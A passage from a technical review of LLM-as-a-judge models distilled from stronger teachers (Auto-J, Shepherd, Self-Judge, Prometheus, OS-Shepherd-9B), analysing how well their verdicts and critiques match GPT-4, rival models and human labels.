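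The benefit is smaller if people and GPT-4 make the same mistakes. If all ten of the voters' errors fall on pairs that GPT-4 also gets wrong, the filter keeps 85 pairs, of which 10 (11.8%) are wrong. Such shared mistakes could easily happen. A voter who doesn't know why there are seasons may choose a fluent answer that attributes them to the distance to the Sun, and if GPT-4 picks it too, the record stays in the data. The filter also discards pairs where GPT-4 was right and the voter was wrong, which is where a strong teacher has most to add.

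The label doesn't verify GPT-4's reasons. GPT-4 can pick the right answer for a bad reason, and when choosing between two answers it will sometimes be right by luck. Li and colleagues illustrate their format with a sample critique that compares two fixes for a PowerShell script. It lists six factors, most of which repeat the point that the second answer uses the right option to suppress prompts. A student trained on critiques like this learns to present one observation as several.

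The filter also seems to remove many ties, which make up 7% of Auto-J's pairwise training examples but 27% of the human labels in its test set. The comparison is rough because the team built the two sets differently, but keeping only examples where GPT-4 agrees with the human vote will drop most ties if GPT-4 usually names a winner. The 960 single-answer examples had no such check, because Chatbot Arena visitors vote between answers and don't score them.

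Every pairwise verdict kept for training matches a human label, so the verdicts could have come from people alone. GPT-4 contributed the critiques and the choice of which pairs to keep. Li and colleagues trained a version of the judge on the verdicts without the critiques, and it agreed with people about as often as Auto-J, roughly 55% of the time. A scalar reward model trained on the same pairs reached 54.5%. The critiques therefore had no measurable effect on pairwise accuracy, though they gave users an explanation to read. Pointwise scoring may be different, because Prometheus got worse when Kim and colleagues removed the critiques from its training text.

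### Shepherd, a critic trained on people's critiques

Shepherd's training critiques came from people, although it often appears in lists of distilled critics. Wang and colleagues collected most of the critiques from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and from 16 of the more serious Reddit communities. They treated each post as a question, each direct reply as an answer and each reply to that answer as a possible critique. To identify actual critiques, they searched for phrases such as "beg to differ" or checked whether the answer's writer had later edited it.

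Forum critics are sometimes wrong, so the team used votes as a check, much as Li and colleagues used human labels. A critique that pointed out an error needed a net score above 2 and more votes than the answer it criticised. Votes measure approval of the critique itself, which Auto-J's filter could not do, but a critique that passes may still be rude or incomplete. One training example, about support for an Internet Explorer feature, tells the answerer "You are obviously wrong" and ends with "Someone pls kill IE."

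The team also hired expert annotators to criticise answers to questions on reasoning, common sense and summarising. The annotators saw a correct answer next to the one they were judging, which made mistakes easier to find. The team kept 1,317 examples after removing unsuitable ones. The vendor quoted $8 per example, about 200 times what Zhu and colleagues paid for a GPT-4 judgment. The whole training set had about 8,000 examples.

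GPT-4 did not help write the training critiques. Wang and colleagues read sample critiques from different stages of training and chose the three best versions of the model, and GPT-4 picked one of the three. GPT-4 and human reviewers both graded the finished model.

Shepherd and the 7B SelFee are both built on LLaMA-7B. SelFee had about 22 times as much training data, but human reviewers still preferred Shepherd's critiques overall. A large volume of ChatGPT feedback was therefore not enough to make SelFee the better critic. The comparison does not show whether Shepherd's advantage came from human authors, careful filtering or both.

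### Self-Judge, with references instead of scores

Ye and Ng wanted neither people's critiques nor a stronger model's scores. They had an open chat model answer 30,000 instructions and then grade its own answers from 1 to 10, with a reference answer in the prompt. They adjusted each grade using the similarity between the answer and the reference. To measure this, an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between the two lists shows how alike they are. The final score is a weighted average:

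s = α × s₁ + (1 − α) × s₂

where s₁ is the model's own grade and s₂ is the similarity converted to the same ten-point scale. If the model gives itself an 8, the similarity converts to a 4 and α is 0.6, the result is 6.4. Ye and Ng then spread the scores evenly over the values from 1 to 10, which prevents the kind of skew found in Auto-J's single-answer data.

The judge, a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, outputs a score and no critique. It has to work without references, because users rarely have one, so Ye and Ng trained it in two ways at once. For a question q, an answer a, a reference r and a score s, the loss for one example is

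L = − log p(s | q, a, r) − β log p(s | q, a) + γ KL[ p(s | q, a) ‖ p(s | q, a, r) ]

The first term trains the model to predict the score with the reference, and the second trains it to predict the score without the reference. The KL term pulls the prediction made without the reference towards the one made with it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Ye and Ng called this self-distillation because both predictions come from the same model. They set β to 2 and γ to 0.3.

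The method was tested on five chat models. The table gives the average correlation between each set of scores and GPT-4's on 850 test instructions.

| Source of the scores | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| The chat model's own grades | 0.115 | 0.479 |
| Cosine similarity only | – | 0.483 |
| Own grades and similarity combined | – | 0.600 |
| Self-Judge | 0.587 | 0.703 |
| Auto-J | 0.435 | – |

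Without a reference answer, the chat models could hardly grade themselves. Most of the useful signal came from the reference answers. Training carried that signal over to cases without a reference, where Self-Judge was almost as accurate as the combined scores it had learned from. With a reference, it did clearly better than those scores. Ye and Ng thought this was probably because language models can generalise from noisy labels.

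The comparison with Auto-J gives Self-Judge an advantage, because Ye and Ng trained a separate judge for each chat model, on that model's own answers and on instructions from the same collection as the test, while Auto-J was trained on neither. The more elaborate parts of the method did not always help. When the judges ranked 95 models on AlpacaEval, students trained only on the self-grades matched GPT-4's ranking about as well as students trained with the full method.

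Ye and Ng's training scores did not come from GPT-4, and they describe their method as independent of it. But GPT-4 wrote all 30,000 reference answers, because the collected instructions lacked good ones, and supplied the 150 scores used to choose α. By comparison, Li and colleagues kept fewer than 4,400 GPT-4 judgments. Human-written references would remove Ye and Ng's dependence on GPT-4 for reference answers, but they considered them prohibitively expensive. While GPT-4 writes the references, the standard is its own way of answering, as it was for Prometheus.

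## How closely do the students' verdicts match those of their teachers and of people?

In 2023, the 13B student Prometheus matched a stored set of GPT-4's scores more closely than GPT-4 did when it graded the same answers. Kim and colleagues found that, on the Feedback Bench rubrics it had seen in training, Prometheus's scores correlated with the stored ones at 0.861, against 0.742 for GPT-4. Two other versions of GPT-4 had similar correlations (0.754 and 0.745), and the gap was about the same on new rubrics (0.860 for Prometheus and 0.743 for GPT-4), so chance variation in a single run can't explain the result.

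The stored scores were the targets GPT-4 received before it wrote the answers, not grades of the finished answers. When asked for an answer worth a 4, for example, GPT-4 might usually write a good one with a small omission, then overlook the omission when grading it later and give a 5. It would then miss the stored score on every such answer, while a student trained on thousands of them, labelled 4, would get it right. That skill would not help the student grade answers GPT-4 didn't write.

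The same thing happened with Prometheus 2 in 2024. Its larger version, built on Mixtral 8x7B, scored 0.898 on Feedback Bench, against 0.753 for GPT-4-1106. On Preference Bench, a pairwise test derived from the same target scores, it chose the answer labeled correct in 90.65% of pairs, against 85.50% for GPT-4-1106. The 7B version did better than both, at 93.25%, although it was weaker than the larger version on nearly every test whose correct answers came from another source.

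### Matching GPT-4 on answers it did not write

For Vicuna Bench, MT Bench and FLASK, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers written by other models, so the stored scores are real grades. On these benchmarks, the student no longer leads. The table gives each judge's Pearson correlation with the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Judge | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 13B, before training | 0.211 | −0.020 | 0.265 |
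| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.336 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.422 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.467 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.785 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version, run again | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 |

Prometheus beat every model in the table except GPT-4, including a related model five times its size that had not been trained on critiques. But it was still far from matching GPT-4, its teacher. On MT Bench, a straight-line fit to Prometheus's scores accounts for 22% of the variation in GPT-4's scores (the squared correlation), compared with 91% for a second run of GPT-4.

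Kim and colleagues suspected the instructions were the cause. Those in the Feedback Collection are long and detailed, and often include a description of the user's job and situation, while those in the outside benchmarks are short questions, such as one about quantum mechanics. The artificial mistakes in the training answers may also have contributed.

The spread of the scores probably matters as well. If a judge's score is the true score plus an unrelated error, the correlation between the two is

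r = σ_t / √(σ_t² + σ_e²)

where σ_t is the standard deviation of the true scores and σ_e that of the errors. Scores spread evenly from 1 to 5, as in Feedback Bench, have a variance (σ_t²) of 2. A judge whose errors have a variance of 1 then gets r = √(2/3), or 0.82. If the true scores bunch together with a variance of 0.5, the same judge gets √(0.5/1.5), or 0.58, without having become any worse. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 repeated its own scores at 0.952 on MT Bench. But a correlation from a balanced, artificial test set will flatter a judge compared with one from ordinary answers.

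### Agreement with people

The best-known claim for Prometheus is that its scores matched people's as closely as GPT-4's did. Kim and colleagues collected human scores for 45 answers, each with its own rubric. The correlation with those human scores was 0.897 for Prometheus 13B, 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5.

Forty-five answers are too few to show which of the top two, Prometheus and GPT-4, did better. The standard 95% intervals overlap, at about 0.82 to 0.94 for Prometheus and 0.79 to 0.93 for GPT-4. The team also left out all code and maths questions, and acknowledged that GPT-4 was still hard to beat on those. Some of the 45 answers came from Feedback Bench, where Prometheus had an advantage.

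There is a further reason to think that these answers were unusually easy to agree on. Two judges that both follow people closely must also follow each other. If r_AP and r_BP are the correlations of judges A and B with the same human scores, their correlation with each other can't fall below

r_AB ≥ r_AP × r_BP − √[(1 − r_AP²)(1 − r_BP²)]

If the correlations of 0.897 and 0.882 rest on the same human scores, Prometheus and GPT-4 must have correlated with each other at 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58 or more on the 45 answers. On the full Vicuna Bench and MT Bench, their correlation was only 0.47.

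Prometheus 13B did less well on a larger test, MT Bench, which includes human choices between pairs of answers, with ties allowed. It agreed with 57.7% of those choices, against 63.9% for GPT-4 and 34.3% for random guessing. Llama-2-Chat 13B, the model Prometheus was trained from, agreed with 52.3%, and GPT-3.5 with 57.1%. On HHH Alignment, which has 221 pairs that test for helpful, harmless and honest answers, Prometheus 13B reached 79.2% and GPT-4 88.7%. Both tests put Prometheus at a disadvantage, because the judges had no reference answer and it had learned to score single answers, but they are closer to what many users want from a judge.

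#### Auto-J by type of task

Li and colleagues tested Auto-J on 1,392 pairs with human labels, 24 from each of their 58 scenarios. They showed each pair twice, in both orders, and counted a verdict as agreeing only if it stayed the same and matched the person's. Auto-J reached 55.0% and GPT-4 62.3%. (Elsewhere in the paper the two figures for Auto-J and its verdict-only variant change places, 55.0% and 54.8%, which makes no practical difference.)

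People called 27% of the pairs ties, so a judge that always names a winner can agree with them on at most 73%. A judge also gets no credit for a pair if its verdict changes when the two answers are swapped. GPT-4 kept its verdict on 85.9% of pairs and Auto-J on 83.4%. Among the verdicts that stayed the same, GPT-4 matched people on about 73% and Auto-J on about 66%. GPT-4's higher agreement with people therefore comes mostly from which answers it prefers, and only slightly from its consistency.

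The gap varies a great deal between types of task:

| Task group | Llama-2-Chat 13B, before training | Auto-J | GPT-4 | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 20.0% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 20.8 |
| Summarization | 20.8% | 45.8% | 61.1% | 15.3 |
| Exam questions | 27.8% | 38.9% | 51.4% | 12.5 |
| Language-processing tasks | 32.2% | 57.6% | 67.8% | 10.2 |
| Rewriting | 21.7% | 49.2% | 58.3% | 9.1 |
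| Functional writing | 29.6% | 61.7% | 67.9% | 6.2 |
| Creative writing | 32.9% | 59.7% | 65.3% | 5.6 |
| General communication | 35.8% | 55.2% | 52.4% | −2.8 |

The student comes closest to GPT-4 where the better answer is a matter of tone, detail and fit, and falls furthest behind where one answer is right and the other wrong. Without a reference answer, a judge has to find the error in a program or a sum itself. Imitating a few thousand GPT-4 judgments can teach a 13B model what to look for, but it can hardly teach it to program. Training also helped the student least on exam questions, where it improved by 11 points, compared with 25 or more in most groups. The exam group is small, though. At 24 pairs per scenario, its percentages fit a total of 72 pairs, so GPT-4 leads there by nine pairs. In code, GPT-4 leads by about 25 pairs out of 120.

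Auto-J's scores for 1,993 single answers had a correlation of 0.57 with GPT-4's. When Li and colleagues averaged its scores for each of the 53 models on AlpacaEval, the averages correlated with GPT-4's ranking at 0.96. Averaging reduces random errors. If a judge's random error on a single answer has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, its error on an average over 400 answers is 1.5/√400, or 0.075. A judge that is too unreliable to grade one essay can therefore still rank models quite well. Averaging does not reduce consistent errors, such as a bias toward one model's style.

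#### Prometheus 2 and the teacher's rivals

Kim and colleagues measured how closely Prometheus 2 agreed with its teacher, with a rival closed model (Claude 3 Opus) and with people. FLASK is the test that has verdicts from all three.

| Judge | Correlation with GPT-4-1106 | With Claude 3 Opus | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B, before training | 0.483 | 0.495 | 0.420 |
| Prometheus 13B (2023) | 0.462 | 0.470 | 0.449 |
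| Auto-J | 0.430 | 0.370 | 0.473 |
| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | 0.659 | 0.626 | 0.555 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.736 | – | 0.573 |
| GPT-4-1106 | – | 0.736 | 0.679 |

By 2024, the student matched people about as well as Claude 3 Opus did, but clearly less well than its teacher. It also agreed with GPT-4 nearly as much as Claude did, with almost equal scores on Vicuna Bench (0.685 for the student and 0.694 for Claude). GPT-4's agreement with another strong closed model is a fairer yardstick for the student than its agreement with itself, because Claude's disagreements with GPT-4 are not considered failures.

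In pairwise judging, GPT-4-1106 agreed with people 84.7% of the time on average across the three tests in the earlier comparison of training methods. The larger Prometheus 2 averaged 79.2%, closing a little under half of the gap between the untrained Mixtral and GPT-4.

### Why matching the teacher is a different target from matching people

A student can get closer to its teacher without getting closer to people. Suppose both pick the better of two answers, and the teacher agrees with people on 80% of pairs while the student agrees with the teacher on 90%. If the teacher agrees with people on all of the remaining 10%, the student agrees with people on 70% of pairs. If the teacher disagrees with people on all of them, the student agrees with people on 90%. The student's agreement with its teacher alone doesn't show whether the student matches people better or worse than the teacher does.

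The range is wider still for correlations. On FLASK, Prometheus 2 correlated with GPT-4 at 0.659, and GPT-4 correlated with people at 0.679. By the formula above, the correlation between the student and people could be as low as −0.10, so a student could in principle follow its teacher this well and still be uncorrelated with people's scores.

Prometheus 2's correlation with people was 0.555. If it had learned only GPT-4's opinions, with some noise added, the expected correlation would be about 0.54. This estimate multiplies the student's correlation with GPT-4 by GPT-4's correlation with people (0.659 × 0.679), then divides by GPT-4's correlation with itself, because GPT-4's own random variation lowers both correlations. Kim and colleagues had measured that self-correlation at 0.835 on FLASK, for an earlier version of GPT-4. This rough calculation suggests that Prometheus 2 agreed with people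 mainly because GPT-4 did. Such a student will also learn its teacher's disagreements with people.

Grading against the teacher makes this worse because it rewards imitation. If the teacher misses a mistake, a student that also misses it gains a point and one that notices it loses a point, so no student can measure as better than its teacher. Chaganti (2026) faced this problem in *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, which trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to summarise news articles as an 8-billion-parameter teacher does. To avoid what the paper calls "teacher-mimicry bias", the graders compared each summary with the full article and never saw the teacher's version as a standard. Chaganti also chose three graders from model families other than the teacher's and the student's, since models tend to favour text from their own family. The same precautions apply to judges, with a human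 label or a checkable answer in place of the article.

A judge's verdicts can also be compared with known answers, and a judge that does well on that test may agree poorly with teachers or people. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small open models as judges. On questions with a known correct answer, the best was Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters. On MT Bench, where the judges were compared with two much larger open models, Phi-4 fell to ninth place with a rank correlation of 0.21. Phi-4-Reasoning, a variant trained to reason at length, came first with 0.57. The two tests also use different kinds of task, so the change of standard may explain only part of the change in ranking. Still, an agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing whose verdicts the judge was compared with.

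### Open judges on the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks rely more on verifiable differences between answers. JudgeBench, from 2025, pairs an objectively correct answer with an incorrect one. According to Laddha and colleagues, its makers found that even GPT-4o performed close to chance on the hard pairs. In RewardBench 2, the judge must pick the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

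The best open models now score well on a mixture of such tests. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) pooled 4,850 judgments from RewardBench (the predecessor of RewardBench 2, with pairs of answers), JudgeBench and HaluEval, a test of whether a text contains invented facts. It mainly studies JEV, a model that takes a question with a fixed list of labels and returns a probability for each label in one pass. JEV was right on 88.3% of the judgments. Six open-weight models of the same type were within sampling error of that, and the best of them reached 89.0%. These models write no critiques, so they don't explain why an answer lost. The comparison covers finished models with different designs, so it can't show whether learning from a stronger model's verdicts helped any of them. The pooled scores also don't show how the models did on JudgeBench alone.

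An open model with a specialised design can still judge poorly. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined an open model that chooses answers by how similar their numerical representations are to the question's. It scored 54.9% on RewardBench, 35.1% on RewardBench 2 and 47.5% on JudgeBench, the last no better than chance. Judges of the same size that generate text scored 14 to 32 points higher, and a reward model of that size scored 29 to 53 points higher.

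The researchers then trained the model's final layers further. Accuracy rose from 62.3% to 76.4% on fresh examples of the same kind as the new training data. It also rose by 6 points on JudgeBench and 3.5 on RewardBench 2, but fell by 2.8 on RewardBench. The model and its training differ from those of Prometheus, but the result matches the 2023 finding that a judge's gains on its own kind of data shrink on tests from other sources.

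Small general models can also be good judges when they are given the correct answer. In *SLMJury*, Phi-4 gave one-word verdicts on whether solutions to maths, science and general reasoning problems were correct, and was right 89.55% of the time without any training as a judge. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, was right 88.22% of the time. But having the correct answer reduces much of the judging in maths to comparing two numbers, and most of the solutions were correct. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the two models that wrote the solutions solved 95.45% and 82.49%, so a judge that marked every solution as correct would have scored 89%. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test that involves no calculation, the top judges' accuracy fell to between 76% and 80%.

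### The 9B judge in OSReward

The clearest recent case of a small student reaching the level of closed models is in *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which studies judges that decide whether an agent operating a computer has finished its task. The judge reads the instruction, the agent's steps and reasoning, and the last five screenshots, then answers success or fail.

The team collected 1,019 recordings on web, mobile, Ubuntu and Windows. Three people labelled each one independently, and when they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined it together. The 27 general models ranged from 69.4% to 89.7% accuracy, with Claude Opus 4.8 at the top. The team's 9B judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, reached 86.1%. The 17 closed models also averaged 86.1%, so the claim that the student matches the average closed model holds on this test. That average includes cheap and old models such as GPT-4o (81.0%),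 and the three best closed judges scored more than three points higher than the student.

#### How the team trained it

OS-Shepherd-9B is a judge distilled from a group of teachers. Several strong models judged each training recording, some of them more than once with different numbers of screenshots. The team kept a recording only when the verdicts were nearly unanimous and the strongest judges all agreed, which left about 85% of the recordings. The training set used no human labels. The written reasoning normally came from one strong judge, because mixing styles had made early training unstable. When that judge disagreed with the group's verdict, the team used the reasoning of a judge that agreed with the group.

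They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 96,600 such examples, followed by a round of reinforcement learning aimed at failed runs that look like successes. The published scores are for the finished model, so they don't show the separate effects of imitation and reinforcement learning.

Checking for agreement among models costs much less than Auto-J's check against people's votes, but both let shared mistakes through. The agreement check also discards doubtful recordings, which are the ones a judge most needs to practice on.

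#### What the headline figure hides

The benchmark includes a hard set of 284 recordings, most of which the human annotators had disagreed about. Here is how the student compares with the model it started from and with Qwen3.5-397B, a general open model about 44 times the student's size.

| Judge | All recordings: accuracy | All: balanced accuracy | Hard set: accuracy | Hard set: balanced accuracy |
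|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 76.7% | 79.4% | 39.4% | 55.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 86.3% | 60.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, prompt only | 85.8% | 86.9% | 58.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 90.0% | 69.7% | 69.7% |

On the hard set, training raised the 9B model's accuracy from 39.4% to 60.2%, mostly by making it less ready to call a run a success. Strictness helps on this set because 70% of the runs are failures, and a judge that always answered "fail" would score 70%, as much as Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model caught 57.6% of the failures, up from 14.1%, but recognised only 66.3% of the successes, down from 97.7%. Balanced accuracy, which weights successes and failures equally, rose by six points, so the model also became somewhat better at telling them apart. The added strictness is still useful to a team that trains an agent on the verdicts, because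 a false success rewards the agent for failing.

### Does a specialised student still beat a strong general model?

In 2023 it did. Prometheus 13B was better than Llama-2-Chat 70B on all three outside benchmarks and on human preferences. The lead over general open models has since become thin or has vanished, as accuracy against human labels shows:

| Test | Specialised student | Same model before training | Best general open model in the comparison |
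|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench choices, with ties (2023) | Prometheus 13B, 57.7% | 52.3% | Llama-2-Chat 70B, 53.7% |
| MT Bench choices, without ties (2024) | Prometheus 2 8x7B, 72.0% | 71.4% | Mixtral 8x7B, 71.4% |
| OSReward, all recordings (2026) | OS-Shepherd-9B, 86.1% | 76.7% | Kimi-K2.5, 85.9% |

The 2024 row is the least favourable result for Prometheus 2, which gained eight points over Mixtral on HHH Alignment and six on Auto-J's test. But in that row, training on 300,000 records of GPT-4 feedback barely changed a good base model's score on one widely used measure of human preference. On OSReward, the student and Kimi-K2.5 differ by two recordings in 1,019.

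Sun and colleagues also trained a 35B judge by the same recipe. Its base model was stronger than the 9B judge's, so it had less to gain from the teachers' verdicts. Its score on the full set rose by about three points, against nine for the 9B judge, and ended at 85.6%, no better than the smaller judge's.

The student does cost much less to run. Judging the full OSReward set once costs about $1.36 with the 9B judge, about $45 with GPT-5.5 and about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8. Sun and colleagues estimate that one modest reinforcement-learning run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $68 with their judge and about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. At that volume, a small judge that equals a 397B model is an achievement. Their 9B judge also agreed with the checking programs of three other computer-use benchmarks more often than the 397B model did, so its advantage extended beyond the team's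 own data.

Teams that need fewer verdicts across many kinds of task seem to prefer a general model. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for running judges on standard benchmarks, uses Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model with no special training as a judge, to grade eight other open models on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and a multilingual test. As one would expect, larger versions of Qwen3.5 scored higher on most of the benchmarks. This is a weak check on the judge, because it tests averages over many answers rather than single verdicts, and even Auto-J could rank whole models in 2023.

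## Are the written critiques as good as the teacher's?

A judge can give the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose a judge gives 2 out of 5 to the answer that attributes the seasons to the Earth's distance from the Sun, and its critique is that the answer is too short for a ten-year-old. The score is correct, so every measure of agreement counts it as a success. But a developer who followed the critique would get a longer answer with the same wrong explanation. Good verdicts are therefore weak evidence of good critiques, and researchers have to test the critiques separately.

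### Does learning the critiques improve the verdicts?

The two best-known experiments gave conflicting results. Kim and colleagues retrained their 7B student on the scores alone, without GPT-4's critiques. The table shows the correlation with GPT-4's scores and includes the untrained model for comparison.

| 7B model | Feedback Bench, rubrics seen in training | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
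|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat, before training | 0.485 | 0.463 | 0.175 |
| Trained on scores only | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Trained on critiques and scores | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |

On Feedback Bench, the scores alone produced about half of the improvement over the untrained model. On Vicuna Bench, where other models wrote the answers, they produced about 84%. But Li and colleagues saw no benefit from the critiques with Auto-J, where agreement with people was 54.8% with them and 55.0% without.

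Part of the conflict may be noise. Vicuna Bench has only 80 answers, and a correlation near 0.45 on 80 answers has a standard error of about 0.09. The drop from 0.457 to 0.413 is half that size, so it could easily be chance. Feedback Bench has 1,000 answers in each half, and a drop of 0.19 there is certainly real. Auto-J's test has 1,392 pairs, so each agreement rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points. That test is probably too small to detect a one-point gain, but it is large enough to detect a gain the size of the one on Feedback Bench.

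The benefit is therefore clear only on answers that GPT-4 wrote to match a preset score. A student trained on GPT-4's critiques of such answers learns to look for planted flaws, which helps less on ordinary model answers.

Writing a critique first may also help more when a judge scores a single answer than when it chooses between two. A pairwise judge can compare the two answers directly, while a pointwise judge has to place one answer on a scale, and spelling out its faults first might help with that. This is consistent with JudgeLM, whose choices between two answers did not improve when it gave its reasons before its scores. Li and colleagues also found that Auto-J's scores for single answers correlated with GPT-4's at 0.57, against 0.39 for a scalar reward model trained on the same pairs. But Auto-J was also trained on 960 single answers with GPT-4's scores, which the reward model had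 not seen, so the critiques may not explain the higher correlation.

Kim and colleagues' experiment also changed two things at once. The student trained on scores alone had no critiques to learn from and could not write one before scoring. Training a student to write the score before the critique would separate the two effects, because that student would learn from critiques but could not use one to reason before scoring.

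In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared writing the critique before the verdict with writing it after, using general models that act as judges with only a prompt. The judges decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met each item of a rubric, and the majority vote of three stronger models served as the correct verdict. Writing the verdict before the critique gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. The team suggested that a wrong critique can lead a weaker judge to a wrong verdict.

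The results of training new models on these verdicts support the same conclusion. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, the verdict-first order raised one small model's score on a science test from 0.302 to 0.346. With GPT-OSS-20B, a stronger judge, the same model scored 0.334 with either order. Writing a critique first can help the verdict only if the critique is mostly right, and a small judge's critiques often aren't.

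Zhang and colleagues also had another model check whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, critiques did so more often when the judge gave its verdict first. This is expected, because the judge then only has to justify a choice it has already made. The check doesn't test whether the verdict is correct, so a critique that consistently defends a wrong verdict can pass.

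### What people preferred

Kim and colleagues recruited nine crowd workers to compare critiques and split them into three groups, one for each pair of models. The workers scored each answer themselves, chose the better critique and said why they had rejected the other. They preferred Prometheus's critique to GPT-4's 58.62% of the time and to GPT-3.5's 79.57% of the time.

The evidence that Prometheus writes better critiques than its teacher, GPT-4, is thin. Only three people compared the two. If each of them judged the 45 answers used for the human scores, there were at most 135 votes, and Prometheus's lead over an even split is no more than about two standard errors. The votes are also not independent, because several concern the same answer. The comparison left out code and maths, where a critic most needs to be right.

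The workers rejected GPT-4's critiques mainly because they were too general or abstract, and Prometheus's mainly because they were too critical. Kim and colleagues thought that training only for evaluation had biased Prometheus toward pointing out things to improve. A simpler explanation may be that the training data had equal numbers of answers at each score from 1 to 5. Four in five therefore fell short of full marks, which could have led the model to find faults in ordinary answers too. People may like a critic that takes a clear position, but developers have to deal with its false alarms.

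#### Auto-J

Li and colleagues ran a larger test, in which four graduate students and GPT-4 graded the same critiques of 232 answers. The students and GPT-4 had the same instruction, to choose the better critique based on correctness, comprehensiveness and specificity, or to call a tie.

| Rival critic | People: Auto-J won / tied / lost | GPT-4: Auto-J won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 107 / 41 / 84 | 126 / 2 / 104 |
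| GPT-3.5 | 117 / 72 / 43 | 171 / 5 / 56 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B, before training | 114 / 80 / 38 | 196 / 2 / 34 |
| SelFee | 182 / 28 / 22 | 218 / 1 / 13 |

Auto-J clearly beat the weaker critics. Its lead over GPT-4 was smaller, winning 56% of the pairs on which people chose a winner, which is again less than two standard errors from an even split.

The comparison also favored Auto-J. Li and colleagues had trained it to imitate a carefully prompted GPT-4, but they compared it with a GPT-4 that had only a single short instruction to write critiques and give a rating. The choice of answers helped too. The models critiqued the less preferred answer of each pair, which normally had shortcomings to point out, and Auto-J had been trained on critiques that list only shortcomings.

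In one of the Auto-J paper's own examples, a user asks for the best way to cook salmon on the grill. The answer recommends medium-high heat, with the fish cooked skin-side down for 5 to 7 minutes until it flakes easily with a fork, then turned and cooked for another 3 to 4 minutes. Auto-J's critique faults the answer for lacking specific temperatures or cooking times, then quotes the times. It also says the answer doesn't explain in detail how to tell when the salmon is done, although the answer gives the fork test, and suggests adding citations. GPT-4's critique is short and credits the answer with the heat, the times and the fork test, but the graders preferred Auto-J's.

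#### Shepherd

Wang and colleagues compared Shepherd, which was trained on people's critiques, with GPT-3.5 (as ChatGPT), SelFee and Alpaca, an early imitation of an OpenAI model. They did not compare it with GPT-4. People preferred Shepherd's critiques to SelFee's 59.7% of the time and to ChatGPT's 49.6% of the time, effectively a tie.

Shepherd's critiques varied more in quality than ChatGPT's, though the two tied. When people rated the critiques from 1 to 7, most of ChatGPT's got a 4, which meant that the critique was right about whether the answer was correct but added little. Shepherd's got more 7s, for naming the main error and suggesting a useful fix, but also more 2s, for calling a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. A team that reads every critique might well choose Shepherd, since a person can discard the bad ones, but ChatGPT's critiques would be safer for a program that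 acts on them automatically.

People are not perfect graders of critiques either. In one example, an answer attributes the body odour of old people to the compound nonenal, and a critique corrects this to nonanal. Wikipedia mentions one study that links the odour to nonenal and another that did not find nonenal but found more nonanal. A grader without a background in chemistry would struggle to tell whether the correction is an improvement.

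### GPT-4 as a grader of critiques

Expert graders are expensive, so researchers often have GPT-4 grade the critiques too. Li and colleagues noticed that when GPT-4 compared Auto-J's critiques with those of other models, it almost never called a tie, whereas people called ties in over 30% of comparisons with some models. They suspected that the clear structure and readability of Auto-J's critiques led GPT-4 to pay less attention to the content.

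The figures support this only in part. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 preferred Auto-J's critiques to Llama-2-Chat's 85% of the time, and people did 75% of the time. But against Vicuna, another open chat model, GPT-4 preferred Auto-J 78% of the time and people did 87% of the time, and against GPT-3.5 their rates were within three points of each other. So GPT-4 did not consistently rate Auto-J higher than people did. The disagreement between GPT-4 and people is clearer by type of task. This table compares Auto-J's critiques with GPT-4's, leaving out ties.

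| Task group | People: Auto-J won–lost | GPT-4: Auto-J won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| General communication | 35–10 | 28–20 |
| Functional writing | 27–7 | 17–22 |
| Rewriting | 12–5 | 12–8 |
| Summarization | 6–4 | 8–4 |
| Code | 6–9 | 12–8 |
| Creative writing | 11–16 | 23–13 |
| Exam questions | 2–8 | 3–9 |
| Language-processing tasks | 8–25 | 23–20 |

The two graders chose different winners in four of the eight groups, and their similar totals are partly luck. In the human grading, Auto-J's whole lead came from general communication and functional writing, where it won 62 to 17. GPT-4's critiques won 67 to 45 in the other groups. Auto-J's verdicts show much the same pattern.

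Wang and colleagues found worse problems when GPT-4 rated critiques one at a time. The table gives the average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, over their seven test sets.

| Critic | Rated by people | Rated by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 2.82 | 4.69 |
| SelFee 7B | 3.60 | 5.49 |
| ChatGPT | 4.31 | 6.25 |
| Shepherd 7B | 4.55 | 5.37 |

(The human averages printed in the paper are slightly different and put ChatGPT ahead of Shepherd, 4.59 to 4.41, but they don't match its scores for the separate test sets.)

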